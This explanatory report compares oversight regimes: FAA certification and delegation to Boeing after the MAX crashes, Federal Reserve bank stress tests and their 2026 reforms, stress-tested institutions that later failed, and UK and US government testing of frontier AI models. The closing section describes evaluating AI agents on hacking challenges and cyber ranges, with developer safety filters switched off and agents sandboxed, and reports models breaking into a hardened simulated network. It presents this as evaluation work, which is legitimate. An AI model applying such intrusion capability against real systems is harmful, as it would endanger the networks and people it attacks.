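In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the agency delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law also strengthened staffing in the office that oversees Boeing and allowed larger fines for companies that pressure delegated employees.

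Two years later, Congress softened one part of the law, which barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for alerting the crew to failures. Two later versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, were going to miss that deadline. Congress lifted it and instead required Boeing to add other safeguards, including a further check on the angle of attack.

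The inspector general's audit made 14 recommendations that overlap with the law, and the FAA agreed to carry out all of them by the end of 2025. Two were still open in June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, according to the official listing for the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*. One concerns the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. The other, which bears most directly on how the FAA missed the problem, is to update the rule for derivative airplanes that had let reviewers skip the old sensors.

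Boeing still has its delegated authority. An expert panel required by the 2020 law interviewed more than 250 people and made 53 recommendations. According to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*, it found that delegated employees, now about 1,000, still feared retaliation for speaking up, though Boeing had reorganized the unit's management. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years. That September it also let the company resume issuing some of the certificates for individual MAX and 787 airplanes, a job the agency had taken back.

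The Joint Authorities Technical Review still thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough oversight. Most aviation authorities delegate, because it gives them access to more expertise than they have on staff. The review also pointed to the safety record at the time, which was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and a single passenger death on a US airline in more than ten years.

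The second review took the FAA 60,000 hours. At that rate, reviewing all 91 certification plans would have taken 5.46 million hours, or about 2,600 staff-years. That is 525 people working for five years, more than a third of the agency's certification service, to review one derivative of an existing airplane. This is an upper limit, because most plans cover less dangerous things than MCAS and need far less attention. But the FAA can't look that closely at everything, so it has to choose, and on the MAX it relied on Boeing to tell it which changes were important.

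## How the Federal Reserve stress-tests banks

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) relies less than the FAA on the companies it reviews to identify risks. It collects data on individual loans and estimates each large bank's losses with its own models. It had little of this data or modeling in 2009, when it led its first stress test during a financial crisis. That test took about ten weeks.

### Ten weeks in 2009

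In early 2009 investors didn't know what many bank assets were worth or which banks held the worst ones. They also didn't know what the government would do with a bank that ran short of capital, according to Liberty Street Economics (2011), a New York Fed blog. In February the Treasury announced a test of the 19 largest US banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

Bernanke (2009), then the Fed's chairman, reported in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists from three agencies worked on the test. If 150 people worked full time for ten weeks, the test took about 29 staff-years, or 1.5 per bank. The FDA uses nearly four staff-years on a novel drug. But the banks' own employees produced the first set of estimates, and the examiners already knew these banks from years of supervising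 them.

The agencies gave the banks two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one in line with private forecasts and one "more adverse". In the adverse scenario, house prices fell 22% in 2009, and unemployment averaged 8.9% that year and 10.3% in 2010. Actual unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, so the scenario wasn't adverse enough for that year.

Each bank had to estimate its losses and income in both scenarios and send supporting data on its loans and securities. The five banks with the largest trading businesses also estimated what they would lose in a market crash. Supervisors supplied a range of plausible loss rates for each type of loan, and a bank that wanted to use a lower rate had to justify it. Teams that each specialized in one type of asset then compared all 19 submissions. If one bank expected to lose half as much as another on similar mortgages, the team could ask why and change the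 estimate.

*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. Their loan losses would equal 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten banks needed a total of $74.6 billion in additional capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. Supervisors normally keep their findings about a bank confidential, but this time they published the estimated losses and capital shortfall for each bank by name.

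The ten banks had six months to raise the money. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever a bank couldn't get from investors, in return for shares in the bank.

### Information or money

Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, describes the test as an ad hoc attempt to restore confidence in the banks. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, was at the Treasury at the time. Confidence returned, but economists still disagree about how much the test contributed.

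The best-known evidence that the test helped comes from *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2010). It examined how each bank's share price moved around announcements about the test, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Share prices did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected when the results came out. The test therefore gave investors new information, and Morgan and colleagues think this helped end the panic.

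Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found that later Fed tests were informative too. Heitz and Wheeler note that studies of the stock market's response to US and European tests have had mixed results.

The other explanation is that the Treasury's money reassured investors. Bank shares roughly doubled between early March and May 7, when the results were published. The results couldn't have caused that rise, but by then investors knew something about the method and knew that the government would put in capital if necessary. The Fed had also started buying bonds on a huge scale in March, so neither the test nor the Treasury's offer fully explains the rally.

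No bank used the program. Nine of the ten raised the capital without new government money, and GMAC, a car-loan company, got the rest of what it needed from a separate Treasury fund. The offer may still have been necessary, because investors might not have bought bank shares without knowing that the government wouldn't let the banks run out of capital.

The offer probably also made the test more credible. Announcing that a bank was $34 billion short could have started a run on it if nobody had been ready to fill the gap. Supervisors who feared a run would have had a strong reason to find a smaller shortfall, and investors would have known that. Share prices can't show how well the test would have worked without the offer, because investors learned about the test and the offer at nearly the same time.

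The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the 2009 test and concluded that it had largely met its goals of strengthening the banks and restoring confidence. Some participants complained that supervisors should have been more open about their methods, and banks have repeated that complaint ever since.

### The annual test

The Fed has stress-tested banks every year since 2011. The law now requires the test for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, although the smaller of these take part only every other year. The 2026 test covered 32 banks.

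The Fed first writes a scenario that specifies 28 variables, such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall 30%, commercial property prices fall 39% and share prices fall 58%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to financial markets, and the most interconnected ones have to survive the default of the trading partner that would cost them the most.

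Banks send the Fed the data on a set of forms called the FR Y-14. Every month they report on individual mortgages, home equity loans and credit card accounts. Every quarter they report on individual business loans of $1 million or more, along with totals for other loans and details of their securities, trading and income. These records are banking's equivalent of the FDA's patient records, but the Fed receives them continuously, so it can follow a loan for years before it defaults.

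Separate models estimate the losses on each type of loan. For a business loan the basic calculation is:

expected loss = chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed.

If a company owes a bank $5 million, has a 10% chance of defaulting in the scenario and would leave 40% of the debt unpaid if it did, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.40 × $5 million = $200,000. Other models estimate the bank's income and expenses, because a bank keeps earning interest in a recession. The Fed projects the bank's capital over nine quarters and finds the quarter in which it is lowest.

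A hypothetical bank with $100 billion in loans illustrates the rest. The loss rates below are averages for all 32 banks in the Federal Reserve's June 2026 *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*.

| Type of loan | Amount | Loss rate over nine quarters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $40 billion | 1.5% | $0.6 billion |
| Business loans | $30 billion | 9.0% | $2.7 billion |
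| Commercial property | $20 billion | 8.8% | $1.8 billion |
| Credit cards | $10 billion | 17.1% | $1.7 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | $6.8 billion |

Regulators measure capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, in which safer loans count for less. Most mortgages count for half their value and this bank's other loans count in full, so it has risk-weighted assets of $80 billion. Suppose it starts with $9.6 billion of capital, or 12% of those assets, and would earn $4.3 billion before loan losses over the nine quarters.

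- The bank's loss before tax is 6.8 − 4.3 = $2.5 billion.
- Tax relief covers about $0.5 billion, which leaves a loss of $2.0 billion.
- Its capital falls to 9.6 − 2.0 = $7.6 billion, which is 9.5% of $80 billion.

The legal minimum is 4.5%, so the bank passes easily. But the result also determines how much capital it must hold in normal times. The Fed takes the fall in the ratio, here 2.5 points, and adds a year of planned dividends. If those are $0.4 billion, or 0.5 points, the bank gets a stress capital buffer of 3.0%. No bank's buffer can be lower than 2.5%. This bank must hold 4.5% + 3.0% = 7.5%, and the very largest banks must hold more. A bank that falls below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

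The buffer is supposed to leave a bank with just enough capital after the scenario's recession. If our bank started at 7.5%, it would finish at 4.5% after its losses and dividends. If its loan losses were 10% higher than the Fed projected, it would finish at about 3.8%. A fairly small error in the models could therefore put a bank that holds only the required capital below the minimum.

Results vary widely between real banks. First Citizens had the lowest in 2026. Its capital ratio fell from 11.2% to 6.7% in the test, because it would earn $6.5 billion before loan losses but set aside $14.5 billion for bad loans. Goldman Sachs's ratio fell from 14.3% to 11.4% and then rose to 16.5% by the ninth quarter, which is why the Fed uses the lowest point rather than the last one.

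Passing a test means that a named hazard didn't turn up under stated conditions. When a bank passes the Fed's stress test, the Fed concludes that the bank would keep enough capital in one particular recession, if the Fed's models are about right. In the spring of 2020, unemployment went well above 10%, but banks lost far less than a stress test would have predicted because the government sent households and businesses huge amounts of money. Elsewhere, banks have passed stress tests and failed soon afterward.

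### Who checks the models

The Fed doesn't appear to publish a count of the staff who run the annual test. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the memo on its proposed reforms, has 33 authors, a third of them from the legal division. Most of the supervisors who deal with banks day to day work for the 12 regional Reserve Banks, not the Fed's board in Washington. The Fed charges large banks for the cost of supervising them but passes the money to the Treasury, so the fees don't pay its staff directly.

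A separate group of Fed employees validates the models by checking the theory, data and code that other employees used to build them. Since 2012 the Fed has also taken advice from a council of outside academics. In 2015 the Fed's inspector general raised concerns about how the Fed staffed the validation work.

The GAO went further in 2016 and made 15 recommendations. It found that the Fed checked its models one at a time but hadn't worked out how uncertain the final capital ratio was when the models were combined. Errors can add up if, for example, several models rely on the same mistaken assumption about house prices and are all wrong in the same direction. The GAO also questioned whether a single severe scenario was enough.

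Even a large validation team would have trouble with the main question of whether the models can predict losses in a severe recession. The US has had only one deep banking crisis since the 1930s, and the Fed started collecting its detailed loan data after that crisis. Validators can test the models against ordinary years and whatever older data exist, but this record includes very few severe crises.

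### Why the Fed kept its models secret

Until recently, banks learned the scenario only after the date on which the Fed recorded their loans, and the Fed never published its models in full. The Fed withheld this information because banks that know exactly how it will calculate their losses can arrange their assets to look safe on the day it records them, according to *Transparent stress tests?*, a 2016 post on Money and Banking, a blog by two economists.

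Suppose our bank learns that the Fed's model predicts a 5% loss on a type of business loan on which the bank itself expects to lose 9%. It moves $5 billion into these loans from ordinary business loans, for which the model predicts a 9% loss. The projected loss falls by 5 × 0.04 = $0.2 billion, and the bank's buffer falls by about 0.2 points after tax, though the bank is no safer. If these loans also pay more interest, every bank that reads the model has a reason to buy them, and the whole industry would then concentrate in the assets that the Fed understands least.

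The case against secrecy is also strong. A buffer works like a law because it limits what a bank may do with its own money. A bank that can't see the model can't tell whether the Fed has made a mistake, and the Fed does make mistakes. Goldman Sachs challenged its result in 2024, and the Fed cut its buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%. Morgan Stanley got its buffer cut from 5.1% to 4.3% in 2025.

Academics and investors can't check a secret model either. Aiken and colleagues expect publishing the models to increase confidence in the test's fairness and bring in suggestions that improve it. They also admit that banks might all copy the Fed's models, and that the Fed might take longer to fix a model while risks build up.

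Both successful challenges led to lower buffers. This is unsurprising, because a bank has no reason to report that the Fed has underestimated its losses. Barr thinks the same will happen on a larger scale now that the models are public.

### The lawsuit and the reforms

In December 2024, the day after the Fed said it would make the test more transparent, the Bank Policy Institute and other business groups sued it in a federal court in Ohio. The groups wanted the Fed to publish the test's components and take comments on them starting in 2026, as US agencies generally must do before issuing a binding rule. They said they did not object to stress tests or to the buffer.

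The Fed conceded most of this in October 2025. It published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models and asked for comments on them. It also proposed to publish the scenario and any material model changes for comment each year. A change would count as material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by at least 0.1. The Fed also proposed to drop a requirement for supporting documents, which its staff expected to save affected banks an average of more than 10,000 pages each.

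Barr voted against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicts that banks will game the models and put less effort into their own risk management. He also objects to the Fed's simultaneous changes to the models. By his account, the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about a percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed's staff expected a new income model to offset most of this, leaving overall requirements about the same. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model will use the industry's own estimates.

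Hardly anyone outside the industry has commented on the scenarios so far. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counts five comments. At least one came from banking associations, according to a later letter from SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group. One round is too little to judge by, but if it is typical, public comments will come mostly from the firms under review and a few of their critics.

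In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider comments on its models before using them. The June 2026 test, which largely reused the previous year's models, therefore had no effect on how much capital any bank had to hold. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented because the decision left buffers at "outdated levels".

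The Fed adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026 by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr voted against them. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects yearly swings in requirements to shrink by about half (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn).

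Averaging alone could produce that reduction. If a bank's result jumps from 3% to 5% and stays there, its buffer will rise to 4% in the first year and 5% in the second. This gives banks more time to adjust, but a bank that has become riskier will spend a year with too little capital by the Fed's own estimate.

Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss. That makes the test harder to game. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. This would remove most of the reason to game the test, but it would also give banks less reason to care about the result.

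### The 2026 results and the staff cuts

All 32 banks passed the Fed's stress test in June 2026. In the test's hypothetical scenario, they would together lose $708 billion, and their capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020.

The Federal Reserve's (2026) explanation is only partly reassuring. Projected loan losses rose, but banks had earned more interest in 2025, and in the models, a bank with higher recent earnings also earns more in a recession. Interest rates also fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the previous one, which helped banks' income.

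The Fed projected that the 32 banks would together make a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion over nine quarters of severe recession. In the 2009 test, the 19 banks' projected income and reserves covered only about three-fifths of their projected losses. Banks are stronger now, with capital ratios more than twice as high as in 2009. But the comparison suggests that the current test may overestimate income. Barr had already described the proposed 2026 scenario as at the low end of severity compared with earlier tests.

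Barr also warned in October 2025 that the Fed might not have enough staff to publish its models and scenarios every year, answer the comments and still run the test on time. Within days Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told employees that the board's supervision and regulation division would shrink by about 30%, from nearly 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026. The plan relied mostly on people leaving voluntarily, which makes it hard for the Fed to control which skills it loses. Some of the division's work may well be unnecessary, and the cuts needn't fall on the people who build and check the models. But 13 of the 33 people who wrote the reform memo came from that division, and the Fed has given it more work each year with fewer people to do it.

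## Stress tests that passed institutions which then failed

A bank can pass a good stress test and still fail, because the real recession may be worse than any scenario a sensible regulator would choose. A test severe enough to rule out every failure would make banks hold so much capital that they might lend much less. A failure alone is therefore weak evidence against a test. It matters more whether the reviewers put in too little effort, chose the wrong scenario, or found the problem and didn't make the firm fix it. Hiring more staff directly addresses only the lack of effort.

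### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for investors. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. A 1992 law had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and required it to use a stress test to set part of their capital requirement. OFHEO spent most of a decade writing the test, which took effect in 2002. In a paper Fannie Mae published that year, three prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

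Based on the figures they reported at the time, both companies easily passed the test in each of its 24 quarters, the last of which ended in June 2008. That September, the government declared them insolvent and took them over. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) rebuilt part of the stress test that OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, ran on the two companies. That part covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of their business. OFHEO had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default, and it never updated the estimates. Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so that any remaining error came from the model. The model predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5% for both 2007 and 2008,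 but the actual rates were about 2.0% and 2.5%.

Re-estimating the same model every quarter on recent loans cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The old data implied that a borrower who had put down less than 10% was four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, recent data implied that the borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Adding local unemployment and county house prices improved the forecasts further. Credit scores and missing income documents, which people often blame for the mortgage crisis, made little difference.

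The scenario was also mild. The law required OFHEO to look for the worst regional losses, and OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then assumed that house prices would move as they had in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. Those prices rose 2% over the first ten quarters and fell 11% from peak to trough, while national prices fell 18% after 2006. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for missing a crash that almost nobody expected, but they criticize it for assuming an early rise, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

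The table gives the quarter in which projected losses would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital for guarantees, 0.45% of the loans.

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Same model, updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Updated model with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

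A better model would have given OFHEO five more quarters of warning, even with the agency's own mild scenario. The right-hand column depends on hindsight. When the government took over the companies, the original model projected losses of 0.51% of the loans in OFHEO's scenario, or about $1,000 on a $200,000 mortgage. The best model projected about 3.7%, or $7,400.

Updating the model would not have taken many people, since three economists and two research assistants did it with data anyone could buy. OFHEO was short of money, but law and politics seem to have held it back more. The law required a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and coefficient as a regulation. To change one, it had to give public notice, take comments and get clearance from other agencies.

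Any change that hurt the two companies would also have met fierce opposition. They spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and Congress set OFHEO's budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, a provision in OFHEO's initial 2005 budget withheld the money until the agency's director was replaced.

The Fed has begun taking comments on its models, which creates a similar risk that it will keep an old model because replacing it is too much trouble. The Fed is in a stronger position than OFHEO was, because it can propose changes every year and Congress doesn't set its budget.

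Even the best version of OFHEO's test covered only the loans the companies already had, and more than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. According to the improved model, the companies could have survived with no capital if the same crash had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. The Government Accountability Office had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative. The objection was reasonable, but leaving out future loans amounted to assuming that the companies would take on no further risky loans.

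### Europe in 2010 and 2011

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a body of national regulators, tested 91 banks in July 2010. Seven fell short of its capital threshold, by a total of €3.5 billion. According to BIS's *EU bank stress tests*, the seven were five Spanish savings banks, Hypo Real Estate of Germany and the Agricultural Bank of Greece. Governments already controlled the last two, so their failing the test can't have surprised many investors.

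Critics called the test too easy, and the scenario partly supports them. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) describes an adverse case in which the EU economy, after shrinking by 4.2% in 2009, doesn't grow in 2010 and shrinks by 0.4% in 2011. The scenario did assume higher loan losses than in 2009, but investors were more worried about government debt. CEBS made banks write down the government bonds they held for trading, but not the ones they planned to keep, which made up the majority. It also didn't test whether banks could keep borrowing.

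Allied Irish Banks only just passed the 2010 CEBS test, according to Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed*. Bank of Ireland passed too. Four months later Ireland asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, largely because of its banks, and in December the state took over Allied Irish. In March 2011 Ireland's central bank, with help from the asset manager BlackRock, concluded that four Irish banks needed €24 billion, nearly seven times the shortfall CEBS had found in all of Europe. The Irish test set a tougher standard, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

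A new EU agency, the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran the next test in July 2011, with a stricter definition of capital. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* covers 90 banks, of which eight had capital shortfalls totalling €2.5 billion. Without the capital that banks had raised or received that spring, 20 would have had shortfalls totalling €26.8 billion. The Irish banks' average capital ratio would have been −0.1% without that capital, rather than 9.8%. The test may have been most useful for encouraging banks to find capital before the results came out.

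This time banks had to set aside money for losses on the government bonds they planned to keep. But the scenario still included no default by an EU government. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that many people thought Greece was very likely to default. The EBA noted that the scenario was consistent with the EU's commitment to prevent a default. In March 2012 private investors in Greek bonds lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

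The EBA could not easily have published losses from an event that EU governments had promised to prevent. Only a more independent tester could have used the scenario investors most wanted to see, however many analysts the EBA had.

In both years the banks did the calculations themselves, and their national supervisors checked them. The EBA, which had only a few dozen staff, then sent results back for correction in three rounds, and some of the corrections changed the results materially. But it relied on the banks and national supervisors to judge the quality of the loans. A national supervisor had a reason to be lenient, because its own government might have to pay for any shortfall it found.

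Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, had one of the better results in the July 2011 stress test, with a capital ratio above 10% in the adverse scenario. By October it needed a rescue, because it had bought long-term bonds with short-term loans that its lenders stopped renewing. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian business for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing.

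The EBA's test measured capital, but Dexia ran out of liquidity, the cash to pay debts as they come due. The EBA had assumed that borrowing would become more expensive in a crisis, but not that banks would be unable to borrow. It warned in its report on the test that funding was a problem and that passing might not be enough. Checking the capital calculations more carefully would have done little for Dexia, because they did not measure its risk of running out of cash.

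In December 2011 the EBA reviewed banks again, valuing government bonds at market prices and setting a higher capital target. It found a shortfall of about €115 billion, compared with €2.5 billion in July. Much of the increase came from the higher target, but investors could fairly wonder why the July figure had been so low.

### What changed in 2014

In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) was about to become the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks, so it had a strong reason to find their bad loans first. It spent about a year examining 130 banks, with more than 6,000 people from its own staff, national authorities and outside firms. That is about 46 people per bank, compared with about eight in the US test of 2009, though few of the 6,000 can have worked on it full time.

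Before applying a scenario, these teams carried out an asset quality review, in which they checked the loan files of about 119,000 borrowers and revalued collateral such as houses and offices. They concluded that banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion and had failed to classify another €136 billion of loans as non-performing. This is the clearest evidence from Europe that examiners find more problems when they put in more effort. The earlier tests had used the banks' own valuations, so even a perfect scenario would have started from the wrong numbers.

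Twenty-five banks fell short by a total of €25 billion, though 12 had already raised enough capital to close the gap. The EBA, which coordinated the stress test, published up to 12,000 figures per bank, compared with about 3,200 in 2011. Detailed data partly make up for a politically constrained scenario. In 2011, for example, an analyst who expected Greece to default could look up each bank's Greek bonds and subtract the loss from its capital.

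The tests' credibility seems to have recovered only in part. Monte dei Paschi, an Italian bank, had the largest capital shortfall in 2014 and the worst result in 2016. The Italian state rescued it in 2017, nearly three years after the tests first identified its weakness. Reviewers had become better at valuing loans, but a capital test still couldn't predict a run. In the 2016 test, Spain's Banco Popular kept a capital ratio of about 7% in the adverse scenario. The following June, its customers withdrew so much money that the authorities declared it failing and sold it to a rival for €1.

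### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold some bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day California's regulator closed it.

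SVB never took the Federal Reserve's stress test. A 2018 law and the Fed's own rule changes in 2019 had raised the size at which banks become subject to the test, and newly covered banks also got a transition period. According to the Fed, SVB would have taken its first test in 2024. Under the old rules, it would have been tested every year from 2020.

But an earlier test might well have passed it. In the adverse scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), short-term rates stay near zero and inflation falls from about 8.25% to 1.25% within three quarters. The rate on ten-year government bonds falls from about 1.5% to 0.75%, but the actual rate rose to about 3.9% by the end of 2022.

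When rates rise, the price of a bond falls by roughly its duration (a measure of how long investors wait for their money) times the change in rates. Take $100 billion of bonds with a duration of six years:

- In the Fed's scenario, they would gain 6 × 0.75% = 4.5%, or $4.5 billion.
- In the real 2022, they would have lost 6 × 2.4% = 14.4%, or about $14 billion.

The scenario would therefore have shown no loss on the bonds that sank the bank. The Fed did include rising long-term rates in a separate market shock, but only for banks with large trading businesses. Some real financial conditions were already tighter by mid-2022 than in the adverse scenario, according to the American Bankers Association's *2022 stress test results and emerging headwinds*. All the banks tested that June still kept more than the minimum capital (Federal Reserve (2022)).

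The Fed assumed falling interest rates in its scenario because rates usually fall in a recession. Its mistake was to rely on one recession scenario when inflation was above 8% and the Fed was about to raise rates.

The accounting rules also hid the losses. At the end of 2022 SVB reported a capital ratio of 12.1%. Under the pre-2019 rules it would have had to deduct $1.9 billion for losses on bonds it might sell. That would have cut the ratio to 10.4%, still well above the requirement. SVB had about $15 billion more in pre-tax losses on bonds it planned to keep, which exceeded its $13.7 billion of capital, but neither set of rules required it to deduct them.

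The old liquidity rules would have been more useful. The Federal Reserve estimates that SVB would have fallen about $14 billion short of them in February 2023. An extra $14 billion would have covered only a third of the first day's withdrawals, though SVB might have managed its money differently from the start under stricter rules.

### Supervisors who saw the problem

A Congressional Research Service summary (2023) includes the argument that the Fed's ordinary year-round supervision should have caught SVB's problems, regardless of how the 2018 law changed the stress test. The Fed's own review, published seven weeks after the failure, largely supports that argument.

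For years the Fed put very little effort into supervising Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, one examiner covered interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and risk models too, in two to three weeks. Supervisors gave SVB the top rating for liquidity. In 2021 a larger team took over, and its first liquidity examination, with specialists from across the Fed, found six deficiencies, some of them fundamental. The team reported them to SVB in November 2021, 16 months before the bank failed.

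The extra staff found the problem, but the Fed kept rating SVB's liquidity as satisfactory. In August 2022 the bank's internal stress test showed it was $18 billion short of the cash it would need to survive 30 days of stress. SVB responded partly by changing the test's assumptions, which reduced the calculated need by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to look at them in 2023.

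SVB broke its own limits on one measure of interest-rate risk for years. Fed examiners could see this in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They had put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first. They also planned to downgrade SVB's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before the Fed had finished the paperwork.

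The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* blames a "too deliberative" approach in which supervisors kept collecting evidence until everyone agreed. New supervisors hesitated to contradict a good rating their predecessors had just given. SVB was also profitable, and the Fed's leadership had been telling supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. This account is critical of the Fed even though the Fed was reviewing its own conduct, which is usually a reason for some suspicion. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) likewise found that supervision hadn't kept up with the bank's risks.

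Some people doubt that tougher supervision is the answer. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had begun to act somewhat like management consultants and should focus on the core financial risks. The record partly supports this, since supervisors wrote much more about SVB's governance and risk-management processes than about whether it had enough cash.

Acting earlier would probably have mattered more than acting forcefully at the end, because in 2021 SVB could still have sold long-term bonds at little or no loss. By late 2022, selling them would have meant admitting the losses that later started the run.

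The Fed had no deadline for acting on its concerns about SVB, and the bank stayed open while supervisors gathered more evidence. By contrast, a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the 777X can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it.

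## What governments have when they test frontier AI models

Neither the UK nor the US requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model, or even to let the government test it. Officials have to negotiate for access, and the developer can release the model before they finish testing it. EU regulators have had stronger powers since August 2026, but these apply mainly to models already on the market.

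### A test from start to finish

In late 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and then published their findings. This makes the test a good example, though it is old for this field.

Agreements were in place before the testing began. The two governments had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI's record of its work, and OpenAI had signed a voluntary agreement with the US institute in August. The testers also had to choose which models were worth testing, and in its first year AISI concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best existing models at general tasks.

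OpenAI then gave the testers access to o1 for a limited period before the release. They tested it on hacking, biology, and software and AI development. For the hacking tests, they connected o1 to a computer through a program that ran the model's commands and sent back the output. o1 often got the format of its commands wrong, so the testers adjusted their prompts and helped it recover from errors. This kind of elicitation uses up testing time. Even after these adjustments, they warned that o1 might be capable of more than they had seen.

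When the US team tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges, it solved 18, and the best comparison model solved 14. This suggests that o1 was somewhat better at this kind of task, but it doesn't show how much o1 would help a real attacker.

The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before o1's release and published a report about two weeks after it. They didn't judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI made the decision to release it.

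AISI's tests have since become much more demanding. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, an AI agent works alone over many steps toward a goal such as finding a protected file. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an old one. They switched off the developers' filters against hacking and ran each agent inside a virtual machine to keep it away from AISI's other systems.

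More recently, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted any route for an attacker to find.

### Staff and money

AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. These figures may be slightly out of date, because the page that gives them still lists a chief scientist who has since left. AISI also has priority access to government computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI pays less than the private sector but has still attracted very good technical people.

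The US center CAISI, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent agency has been filling in since.

The Commerce Department doesn't appear to publish a headcount for CAISI. $10 million would cover 40 people if each cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads and the center spent nothing on computing. The real number is probably lower, though specialists from other agencies sometimes join its tests.

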